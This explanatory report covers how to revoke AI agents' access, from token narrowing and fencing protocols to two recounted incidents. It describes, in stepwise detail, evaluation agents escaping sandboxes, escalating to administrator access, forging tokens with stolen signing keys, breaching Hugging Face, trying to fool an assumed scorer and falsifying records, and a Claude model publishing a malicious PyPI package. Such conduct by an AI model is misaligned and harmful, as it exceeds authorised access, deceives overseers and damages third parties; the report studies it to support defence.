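Each system needed a different repair. Kubernetes had to check permission again just before saving the change. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked permission but lets earlier requests through, and delays the success report until they have finished. For NATS, the repair waits for the jobs that workers have already taken. With the repairs in place, no forbidden effect followed a success report in any trial, and the legitimate work still finished.

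Similar gaps inside the agent's own software explain the late actions Khan found after cancellations. In all five Python frameworks, a tool could still finish its action if it ran on a separate thread (work that runs alongside the main program). When Khan wrote the tool so that Python could interrupt it, cancellation worked in the three frameworks he tested this way. In a JavaScript framework, it failed even then. Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs, could stop a tool that regularly reported back to it, but not one that did not. An operator who presses "cancel" cannot see which kind of tool is running.

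### Tokens that a holder can narrow and pass on

A sub-agent should get less access than the agent that starts it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes two ways to arrange this. In the first, the agent asks the authorisation server to exchange its token for a weaker one. The server then has a record of the new token, which makes revocation simpler, but every hand-over requires a request to the server.

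In the second, the holder makes the weaker token itself, without contacting anyone. Macaroons, one format for this, rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes

σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

The assistant receives the identifier and σ₀. To restrict the token to Thursdays, it uses σ₀ as the key for the next code, and the scheduling agent later does the same with σ₁:

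σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "Thursdays only")

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "room bookings and clashing meetings only")

The room agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and σ₂. The calendar service, which has *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the last code with σ₂. The room agent cannot remove a restriction, because it would need an earlier code that it never received.

The issuer takes no part after the first step, so it has no record that the other two tokens exist. If the manager only deletes the assistant's copy, both sub-agents can keep using theirs. Reporting the revocation to the issuer helps only if the calendar service checks whether the identifier is still valid. A service that does check can refuse all three tokens at once, since every narrowed copy contains the original identifier. To refuse only the room agent's branch, it also needs a way to identify that branch. *Identity Management for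 Agentic AI* finds no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of offline tokens.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, call revocation of purely offline tokens "extremely hard or even impossible". In their example, several agents plan a holiday. A coordinator with a budget of $5,000 gives a flight agent authority to hold seats worth up to $1,500. When the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes the tokens for holding seats and issues new ones for buying them. The traveller can abort everything by revoking the coordinator's token, provided the airline checks the chain of tokens.

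They consider three ways to make that check possible:

- Tokens last about five minutes, and a revoked agent cannot renew them.
- Each token refers to its parent, and the airline checks every link. Revoking any link disables everything below it, but the delay grows with the length of the chain.
- The issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value against which services can test whether a token is still valid. This requires more complicated cryptography.

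Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay of an online check is usually acceptable, though they do not measure it. None of these checks would release a seat the airline was already holding.

Delegation also complicates the use limits that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends. Suppose the assistant's token allows 20 operations and both sub-agents receive narrowed copies. If services count each copy separately, the three agents can perform 60 operations in total. To hold the total at 20, services must count all three agents' operations against the original token's identifier. Even then, one operation can have many effects. The room agent used a single request to book a room every Thursday, or 52 times a year.

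The white paper therefore separates revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes an agent's identity and permissions from every connected system. De-provisioning includes closing down whatever the agent owns or transferring it to someone else. At the office, someone would have to find the weekly booking and decide whether to keep it.

### When a revoked task has come to rest

Zhu and Wang set out to define when an owner may conclude that a revoked grant can cause nothing more. They call the original grant a root, and the state they want to establish "root-scoped authorization quiescence". Here the root is the manager's consent to the assistant's use of the calendar. The task is at rest when these conditions hold:

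- Every service that can carry out a protected action has a fence, a rule that refuses anything relying on the revoked grant.
- Each relevant action that a service accepted before its fence went up has a receipt and cannot lead to further actions.
- Every token, job and sub-agent that relied on the grant has ended, can have no further effect, or now relies on another grant that is sufficient by itself.
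- Everything in transit between services has arrived, met a refusal or expired.

The agent need not be idle. It may go on working for somebody else under a separate grant.

To establish these conditions, Zhu and Wang propose a protocol with six steps.

1. The issuer retires the current version of the grant, a step called the cut. From then on, it refuses to issue or extend anything under that version. It also fixes the list of services involved and of items in transit.
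2. The system finds every token, job and sub-agent whose permission actually rests on the grant.
3. Each service installs its fence. It accepts or refuses an action according to whether the action came before or after the fence in its own log, so the services' clocks do not have to agree.
4. Services reconcile what they have sent each other. Each item has a unique number, and every record of sending must match one record of acceptance, refusal or expiry.
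5. Each service signs a report of its fence, its receipts and any work still open.
6. A verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

At the office, the cut at noon would stop the scheduling agent from getting a token for another sub-agent. The worker submits the twelve cancellations with its own credential, so they could still go ahead until the calendar had a fence that could identify them as the assistant's work despite that credential. The fourth step covers a job that has left the queue but not yet reached the worker. At that moment, the queue and the worker can both correctly show no pending work.

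The protocol also protects shared work. If a colleague has separately asked for the same room, the booking can continue only after the system explicitly transfers it to the colleague's grant and confirms that the remaining action is unchanged. If the booking required permission from both people, it has to stop.

#### How the protocol treats unknown outcomes

Fixed rules determine whether the verdict is "finished", "not finished" or "indeterminate". The verdict is "not finished" if any item is known to be open, even if other reports are missing. It is "indeterminate" if no item is known to be open but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory.

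Zhu and Wang prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable. If the hire firm will neither list its pending work nor install a fence, the company can have the same evidence whether the firm has a delayed charge or nothing pending. A verifier that declares the task finished on that evidence is wrong if there is a delayed charge, while one that never does so fails to recognise when nothing is pending.

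#### What the tests showed

In the tests, a worker process had already scheduled an action before anybody tried to stop it. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still took effect in both cases tried. A cut prevented the action only when combined with a fence. That combination worked in both cases, and also after a restart and when another process was working from outdated information.

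All 17 scenarios ended as the researchers expected. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide or introduce an error.

The tests involved no outside provider, and the "actions" were entries in a local file. The results support the protocol's logic but do not show that calendar services or hire firms could supply the reports. The protocol also assumes that the list of services is complete and that every delegation goes through the issuer, which rules out tokens that agents narrow offline. Its certificate covers only future actions, so it would not reverse a deposit that the hire firm had collected before putting its fence in place.

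### From a receipt to a verdict

Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with lost notices showed that a confirmed delivery can conceal a failed revocation, turn that finding into a contract with six stages:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued the notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
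| C4 | Every listed gateway has applied it and confirmed this |
| C5 | Separate observation shows no further effects during a set period |

A monitoring program specifies the gateways, the expected calls and the period in advance. It reports the revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If it has recorded an effect that should not have happened, a late confirmation from a gateway cannot clear the violation.

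Liu and colleagues compared this monitor with simpler rules on eight scenarios. The revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that stopped at C3 classified all eight as complete, so it was wrong seven times. A rule that stopped at C4 was wrong five times, and the full monitor was right every time. The researchers designed the scenarios, so these are not error rates for real systems. Storing 10,000 observations as evidence took 10.2 seconds in their simple version, which wrote them one at a time.

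A verdict under Liu and colleagues' contract covers only the listed calls and the set period, whereas Zhu and Wang's certificate relies on fences to exclude all later actions under the grant. If the company stopped observing the calendar at five, it could record the revocation as complete an hour before the twelve cancellations.

### Can an owner calculate in advance what to revoke?

Both schemes depend on a list of places where the agent's access may have gone. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general problem behind such a list in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represent a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Commands test whether certain rights are present and, if they are, add or delete rights, rows and columns.

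Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether some sequence of commands could ever put a given right into a cell that lacks it. They showed how to write commands that imitate any computer program, using the table as the program's memory, so that the right appears only if the program halts. An algorithm that could predict whether the right will appear could therefore predict whether any program halts, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

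The theorem does not prevent an owner from analysing a particular system. If no command can create new users, programs or objects, the table has only finitely many possible states, so an algorithm can in principle search them all, though this may take impractically long. Agents' systems rarely meet this condition, because agents start sub-agents, rent servers and open accounts. A scanner for arbitrary delegation rules must therefore sometimes overestimate an agent's reach, miss part of it or give no answer.

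Stricter rules make the problem much easier. In the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder analysed in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Security* (1976), programs are points in a network and rights are links between them. A program with a "take" right over another can copy any of that program's rights, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give that program any right it holds itself. The only other ways to change the network are for a program to create a new point or give up a right.

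If every point in the network is an active program, a program can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects it to a program that already has that right. An algorithm can check this by following the links, in time proportional to the size of the network. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but the running time is still proportional to the network's size.

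Surprisingly, the direction of the links does not matter. Suppose that the room agent can take rights from the scheduling agent, but not the other way round, and that only the room agent can edit the finance calendar. The scheduling agent can still obtain that right if the two cooperate:

1. The scheduling agent creates a helper program, over which it has take and grant rights.
2. The room agent takes the grant right over the helper from the scheduling agent.
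3. The room agent grants the helper its right to edit the finance calendar.
4. The scheduling agent takes that right from the helper.

A company that read the original link as a one-way street would have missed this route.

For real systems, the contrast is a reason to allow agents only a few fixed ways of passing on access, so that the owner can quickly calculate the most access that could have spread. This is an upper bound, like Miller's, and it covers rights but not jobs a service has already accepted. *ResidualAuth* also showed that even an accurate map of access does not determine what a revocation will do. The owner can use a calculation made in advance to see where to look, but stopping the work also requires records of individual grants and jobs.

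### The cost of stopping half-finished work

An owner could revoke everything within the upper bound, but doing so may itself cause damage. If the calendar's fence goes up after six of the twelve cancellations, the other six clashing meetings remain. If the company also cancels the room, the first six groups have lost their meetings for nothing, and somebody with working access has to restore them. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as a separate job that needs its own authorisation.

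*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measures how much healthy work is lost under different ways of stopping agents. It studies faulty data spreading between agents, not revoked credentials, but the operator faces the same choice of how much to stop. In 42 runs with A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further errors in 12. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42, but preserved none of the healthy work at risk.

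Returning to an earlier saved state can also repeat finished work. In LangGraph, a framework Khan also tested, it prevented the errors but reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. Khan found a related fault there, in which an action completed just before a pause for approval could happen again when the run resumed. If that action were the room deposit, the company would pay $1,200.

Emptying the queue is less disruptive but can be done too early. Across seven test workflows, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from tasks that had not yet run.

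Airlock records which agent has read what, so that an operator can trace the faulty data forward. It then looks for a set of switches that separates the affected work from the actions the operator wants to protect, while interrupting as little healthy work as possible. A switch might pause a task, block its output or withdraw one permission. Airlock considers only switches that can take effect before the harmful action does.

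Finding the least disruptive set of switches is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. The difficulty comes from switches that affect several tasks, such as tasks that share a credential. The problem is easy when each switch affects only one task and the switches nest, so that pausing a task also blocks its output, and blocking its output also withdraws its permissions.

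In the 42 runs, pausing every affected agent prevented all further errors and preserved a median of 83 per cent of the healthy work at risk. Using the least disruptive set of switches also prevented all further errors, and preserved a median of 100 per cent. In a test with real lamps and language models, pausing the affected agents left all six of a user's questions unanswered. Using the selected switches instead blocked the faulty lamp commands and let the assistant answer questions, five of the six correctly.

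These results depend on a correct alert, which the researchers supplied, and on every action passing through their software. When they spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the records reached the controller 52 to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further errors.

A company can make it easier to stop one task without stopping others by giving each task its own credential in advance. If the queue worker used a separate credential for the assistant's jobs, the manager could revoke that credential at noon and stop the twelve cancellations without affecting anyone else's work.

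## Credentials the agent finds or forges: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Giving each task its own credential helps only with credentials the owner issued. If the manager revoked every credential the office assistant had been given, the assistant would still have the developer's cloud key.

Someone has to learn that an agent has found a credential, and work out which service issued it, before the rightful holder or that service can cancel it. The cloud key's rightful holder works at the company, but a password on a public website may belong to a stranger who never hears of the agent. Cancelling a found credential can also break whatever legitimately uses it. If the company's nightly backup uses the same cloud key, the backups stop until someone gives the backup program a new one.

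Once the issuer cancels the credential, every copy stops working after the usual delay, including copies the agent has hidden or passed on, so nobody has to find them.

### What an agent can do with a signing key

A stolen signing key causes more trouble than a stolen token. Suppose the assistant finds, in one of the company's backups, the key that the calendar's issuer uses to sign tokens. The assistant can now write a token that names the manager as its user, permits every operation and expires in ten years, and sign it with the stolen key. The calendar service accepts the token because the signature is valid.

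The ordinary ways of revoking a token do little against this. If the service refuses the forged token by its serial number, the assistant can make another with a new number. If the service refuses every token issued before today, the assistant can put a later date in the next one. If the company disables the manager's account, the assistant can name a colleague instead. A service that checks every token with the issuer is better protected, provided the issuer records each token it makes, because the forged one will be missing from those records.

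For self-contained tokens, the remedy is to replace the key:

1. The issuer creates a new pair of keys, publishes the new public key and starts signing with the new private key.
2. Every service that accepts the tokens deletes the old public key.
3. Every legitimate user and program gets a new token, because the old ones no longer pass the check.

In a planned replacement, services accept both keys for a while so that nobody's work stops. After a theft, that overlap would give the thief extra time. The formula for remaining access, *R* = min(*L* − *a*, *d*), no longer helps, because the forger chooses the token's lifetime and date of issue. If a service deletes the old public key after a time *r*, then

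*R* = *r*

for every token the agent has made or will make with the stolen key. The issuer must also shut the agent out of the place where it stores its keys before it makes a new one. Otherwise the agent can read the new key in the same way.

### The evaluation at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI used found credentials and stolen signing keys while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software from OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Many runs used the same credential to read from it.

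The agents ran on two models. One was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

Agents at OpenAI had used found credentials before. On 13 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched the Hugging Face platform with a user's token already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six such tokens and used them to create files and a small relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion. Agents had also begun to leave one another notes in Artifactory, which required only the shared credential they were authorized to use.

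### Administrator access from 26 June

At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. They had created one administrator account by 20:28 and a second by 20:37. By 29 June they were running their own programs inside Artifactory.

By then, revoking the shared credential would have been too late, because the new accounts had their own logins and the programs ran with Artifactory's permissions.

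On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

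### What the revocation of 5 July removed

While restoring Artifactory on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account and programs. They took the installation offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a fresh installation running, had removed the shared credential from new runs and had blocked the route to the known flaw. These steps went well beyond revocation, but they covered only some of what the agents could use.

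| What agents could use | After the measures of 5 and 6 July |
|---|---|
| The shared credential | revoked, and removed from new runs |
| Administrator accounts and programs in Artifactory | gone with the old installation |
| Notes from earlier agents | erased |
| A connection to Artifactory | still there, with some requests blocked |
| Other flaws in Artifactory | still there, and unknown to OpenAI |
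| Other people's credentials on the public internet | unaffected |
| What the models had learned in training | unaffected |

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, an agent again reached the public internet through Artifactory, using a different flaw. By that afternoon, agents had also found a new way to leave notes in Artifactory.

The last row of the table may help explain why the notes came back so quickly. The research model's training had overlapped with the weeks in which earlier agents exchanged notes and reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that some agents had received rewards after using such improvised channels. This probably made the idea more obvious to the model, and revoking a credential does not undo that training.

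The measures worked better against administrator access. On 9 July, agents got Artifactory to issue them one-year tokens without presenting any credential, but these tokens carried few rights, and the agents failed to turn them into administrator tokens. They did not regain administrator access until 13 July, a week after the new installation came online, when they used another previously unknown flaw.

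### From 14 user credentials to forged tokens

Once on the internet, the agents gained access to two systems that OpenAI did not control, and revoking every credential OpenAI had issued would not have ended their access to either. They found a leaked credential for someone's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store files and more credentials. They also broke into an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud provider, and sent many of their later requests from there.

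On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing to the platform, and posted them where other agents could read them. They belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI could not have revoked them. From there, each gain in access led to the next:

1. With a user's credential, an agent could upload a dataset, as any user can. At 04:38 on 11 July, a flaw in the way Hugging Face processed datasets caused one of its production machines to return its own secrets, including credentials. They were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later.
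2. Through a second flaw, agents ran their own commands on a production machine that afternoon, and eventually on 41 of them.
3. From these machines they read secrets stored in the clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the evening they had a key to the company's code repositories and another to its private network.
4. Shortly before midnight, an agent used one machine's credential to read the secret of a tool that manages access to the clusters. That secret revealed about 54 destinations and gave an administrator's view, without the right to change anything, of a cluster's contents.
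5. By 09:50 on 12 July, agents were making their own Hugging Face storage tokens from stolen signing material. With one such token they downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes from a user's account.

The first forged token known to have worked came just over 48 hours after the discovery of the user credentials. If the 14 users had cancelled their credentials on the afternoon of 11 July, the agents could no longer have uploaded datasets in those users' names, but the agents already had production credentials that no user could cancel.

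The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. All five appeared to concern the benchmark or a similar one.

### How many agents took part

The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

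The investigators had good records for these counts: a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to their writers and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

METR's explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught several errors in the results. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some record of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The events of 19 July were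 out of scope, so OpenAI's own account is the main source for them.

The intrusion's average of 2.7 actions a minute combines the activity of many agents, and the pace varied from day to day. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* range from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 (5.3 a minute) on 11 July. At the 11 July rate, the agents together could take about 270 actions with a revoked token that still worked for 50 minutes. A single agent would usually take far fewer.

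### How access to Hugging Face ended

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. METR adds that Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents removed from the customer's application there.

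Some agents were still working when their credentials failed, and their transcripts show how they responded. One considered making a new token, saw that it lacked the necessary access and decided to wait. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded service and also decided to wait. A third posted on the message board that its token had stopped working. None of the three found a way back in, which is good evidence that revocation works when combined with repairs.

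But by then, far fewer agents were running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects an outside process ended them but does not know which.

The intrusion continued after the loss of the coordinators. The remaining agents forged the storage token eight hours later, joined Hugging Face's private network that night and downloaded its source code early on 13 July. Agents had been posting credentials and methods to the board, so their successors could use them without stealing anything themselves.

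Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by a group of independent researchers in September 2026, describes more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had left in public web links. Some of these contained copies of the stolen Hugging Face keys. The links had been public for more than two months, and Hugging Face had not known about this particular collection. It had revoked the keys in July, so the copies no longer worked.

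### Another model makes a new administrator token

Hugging Face could do nothing about the access the agents had gained inside OpenAI. At 08:46 on 13 July, agents used the newly discovered flaw in Artifactory to steal its signing key. They forged an administrator's token with it, and half an hour later they were using the token to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI had not noticed the theft, so Artifactory kept accepting tokens made with the stolen key.

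On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found the encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. The earlier agents had left these in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone in the research environment could read without logging in. The new agents ran on a different internal model, which had been trained differently after its initial stage. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

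The new agents did not need any earlier agent to be running or any earlier token to be valid. Deleting the leftovers from Artifactory would have helped but would not have been enough, because a copy of the key had also gone to an outside site. Only replacing the key or switching off the system that accepted it could make all the copies useless.

Agents went much further into OpenAI's systems that day, gaining full control of a cluster in its cloud and using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in the service where OpenAI stores them. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. After a leak like this, the owner has to treat each of these secrets as a credential the agents have found.

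### The shutdown at OpenAI

The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. At 16:48, while responders were still investigating, an agent created one more administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, ended six programs that agents had started in the cluster and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's request to revoke the credentials was how it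 discovered that the attack it had read about in the news was its own.

Removing the 22 accounts would not have been enough, because anyone with the signing key could create more. OpenAI therefore also cut the research environment off from Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It blocked ExploitGym from starting, initially denied the research workloads outbound network access, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

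OpenAI then turned to the models themselves:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family, and OpenAI locked the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.
- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been receiving a little traffic and which the earlier search had missed.

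The version found on 29 July shows that an inventory of models, like an inventory of credentials, can be incomplete. OpenAI moved the saved versions it had found to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began encrypting them under new keys.

### What the runs had in common

The agents that had held administrator access in June, the agents of 13 July and the agents of 19 July were three different groups. An owner who treated each agent as a separate case of misbehavior and revoked its credentials would have dealt with every agent correctly but missed what passed between them.

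METR describes one such hand-over. About ten hours after the main message board started, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of its own findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments to other agents. If OpenAI had stopped the founder at that point and cancelled everything issued to it, the new agent would have continued the work with the same information.

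Separate credentials for each run would have helped OpenAI see which run had done what. But agents could still have posted stolen credentials to a common board, where later runs could read them. To prevent this, the owner has to clear the storage that runs share, close the channel they use to communicate, and have the issuers cancel the stolen credentials. If the behaviour comes from training, the owner may also have to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did.

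*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's criticism of OpenAI, blames the shared component. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach Artifactory, which had network access. Horatau considers this a kind of separation failure that engineers have known about for decades. The shared component explains how the notes, the internet access and the stolen key could all pass through one system, but the criticism understates the part the agents' abilities played. After OpenAI closed the first route to administrator access, the agents found another flaw in the same software within a week of the restart. A less capable system with the same connection might not have found any flaws.

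### Where narrow permissions held

The agents did not get everything they tried to access. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a Hugging Face production machine and obtained the machine's temporary credentials. These let the agent read information about that machine and the program running on it, but the cluster denied the agent's requests for stored secrets and for wider lists of what the cluster contained.

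The agent that read the access tool's secret on 11 July had also started from a compromised production machine. The credential it took from that machine did permit it to read the secret, which then let it view a whole cluster. Both agents had broken in and held genuine credentials that Hugging Face did not yet know were stolen. The two cases differed in what Hugging Face had allowed each credential to do.

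A narrow permission also limits what a stolen credential can do before anyone notices the theft, whereas nobody can revoke the credential in response until they notice. In another example, nobody had revoked the year-long Artifactory tokens, but they did not make the agents administrators.

Neither case shows that narrow permissions would have contained the agents permanently. Four days later, they got around the limits of the Artifactory tokens by stealing the signing key, which can be used to create tokens with any permissions. Network limits also failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet directly, and it went through Artifactory instead.

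### Reduced safeguards and impossible tasks

OpenAI ran these evaluations to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also ran the models without the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its coding product. After the incident, it tested how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and harness cut that rate by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. METR did not test the classifiers but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An ordinary AI office assistant is therefore much less likely to behave like this.

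The difficulty of the tasks also pushed the agents towards cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into by the route the task prescribes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. However, METR established that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds.

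Investigators disagree about what the agents hoped to find. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the board. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags on the first night.

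On either account, the agents took other people's credentials to get a passing score. In the cases METR examined, they tried to hide their actions from the scorer and showed little interest in human investigators. When their access failed on 13 July, two of the three agents whose reasoning METR quotes decided to wait. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can collect and forge credentials faster than their owners notice, but it did not test revocation against an agent whose aim is to keep its access.

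## Accounts and money the agent obtains for itself

When an agent opens an account for itself with another company, the agent is the only holder, so there is no rightful holder who can cancel the account, as there is with a leaked password. The agent's owner may never learn that the account exists, and usually only the company that issued it can close it.

Suppose the office assistant registers with an outside polling website to ask staff about meeting times. If it signs up with the mailbox the company gave it, the company can read the confirmation message and can usually take over the account by resetting the password. If it signs up with a free mailbox it opened elsewhere, the company receives no message and cannot reset the password. The company can only ask the website to close the account, and the website has no obvious reason to do that at a stranger's request.

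Sign-up pages also change the calculation of what an agent can reach. Suppose the company has revoked everything, so that *H*₀ is empty. If every service demanded a credential, open(∅) would be empty too, and the calculation would end there. But a sign-up page accepts requests from people who have no credential yet, so

*H*₁ = yield(open(∅))

contains every account the agent can get as a stranger. The owner cannot reduce this set by revoking more credentials, only by cutting the agent off from the sites that offer the accounts.

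An agent can sometimes obtain access without registering for an account. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) relays what Anthropic told Axios and the Guardian about one such case. An old version of a Georgia state agency's website issued access tokens to visitors. While working on a statistics project inside Anthropic, Claude requested a token without being asked to and used it to get vote counts that the state normally sells. It did not retrieve any individual voter records. Anthropic had not issued the token, and it responded by blocking such actions on its own side. Earlier in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had listed working around a token or a fee among four kinds of unintended behaviour, all with minimal real-world impact.

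An issuer that knows of the misuse can do more. PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, reported that human attackers in a 2025 phishing attack had created two tokens of their own and uploaded two releases of someone else's project (PyPI, 2025). The tokens no longer work, and the releases are gone. A year after the attack, an AI agent opened a PyPI account for itself.

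### How Claude Mythos 5 got its account

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

In one exercise, built by the outside firm Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its public products.

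Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the follow-up published in September, numbers the model's 1,881 actions, so one can trace how its access grew:

1. At action 30, the model reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the exercise.
2. By action 69, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company to install it. For that it needed a PyPI account, and for the account an email address.
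3. From action 85 to about 300, it tried many email providers and ran into demands for a phone number.
4. Until about action 560, it looked for a phone number. It found no free one, so it tried to get money to pay for one, using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. All of this failed.
5. It went back to email and found a free provider that did not require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. With that address it opened the PyPI account.
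6. At around action 1,400, it published the package, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.
7. One of these systems leaked its credentials. By action 1,560, the model had used them to get into a real security company's live database.

The model had not targeted the security company and had no information that the company existed. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware.

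PyPI's automated defences removed the package within an hour. This prevented further installations but did not affect the credentials the model had already collected. It was preparing another malicious package when the session reached its time limit.

| What the model held | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|
| Credentials that led to the internet | whoever ran the exercise |
| The mailbox | the email provider |
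| The PyPI account and the package | PyPI |
| The security company's credentials | the security company |

Anthropic and Irregular could have acted on the first row alone. Closing the internet connection would have kept this run from using anything else in the table. But the package would have stayed on PyPI until PyPI removed it, and any system that installed it in the meantime would still have run the model's code.

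Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations three days later. The two it had been able to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so they did not know there was anything to close.

### The belief that the internet was a simulation

A person who had to hunt for a phone number and then for money would probably have realised that the exercise was over, and the model did consider this. At action 81, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but concluded that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign of staging, though both the certificates and the date were genuine.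 When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted parts of the simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September because further tests suggested the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

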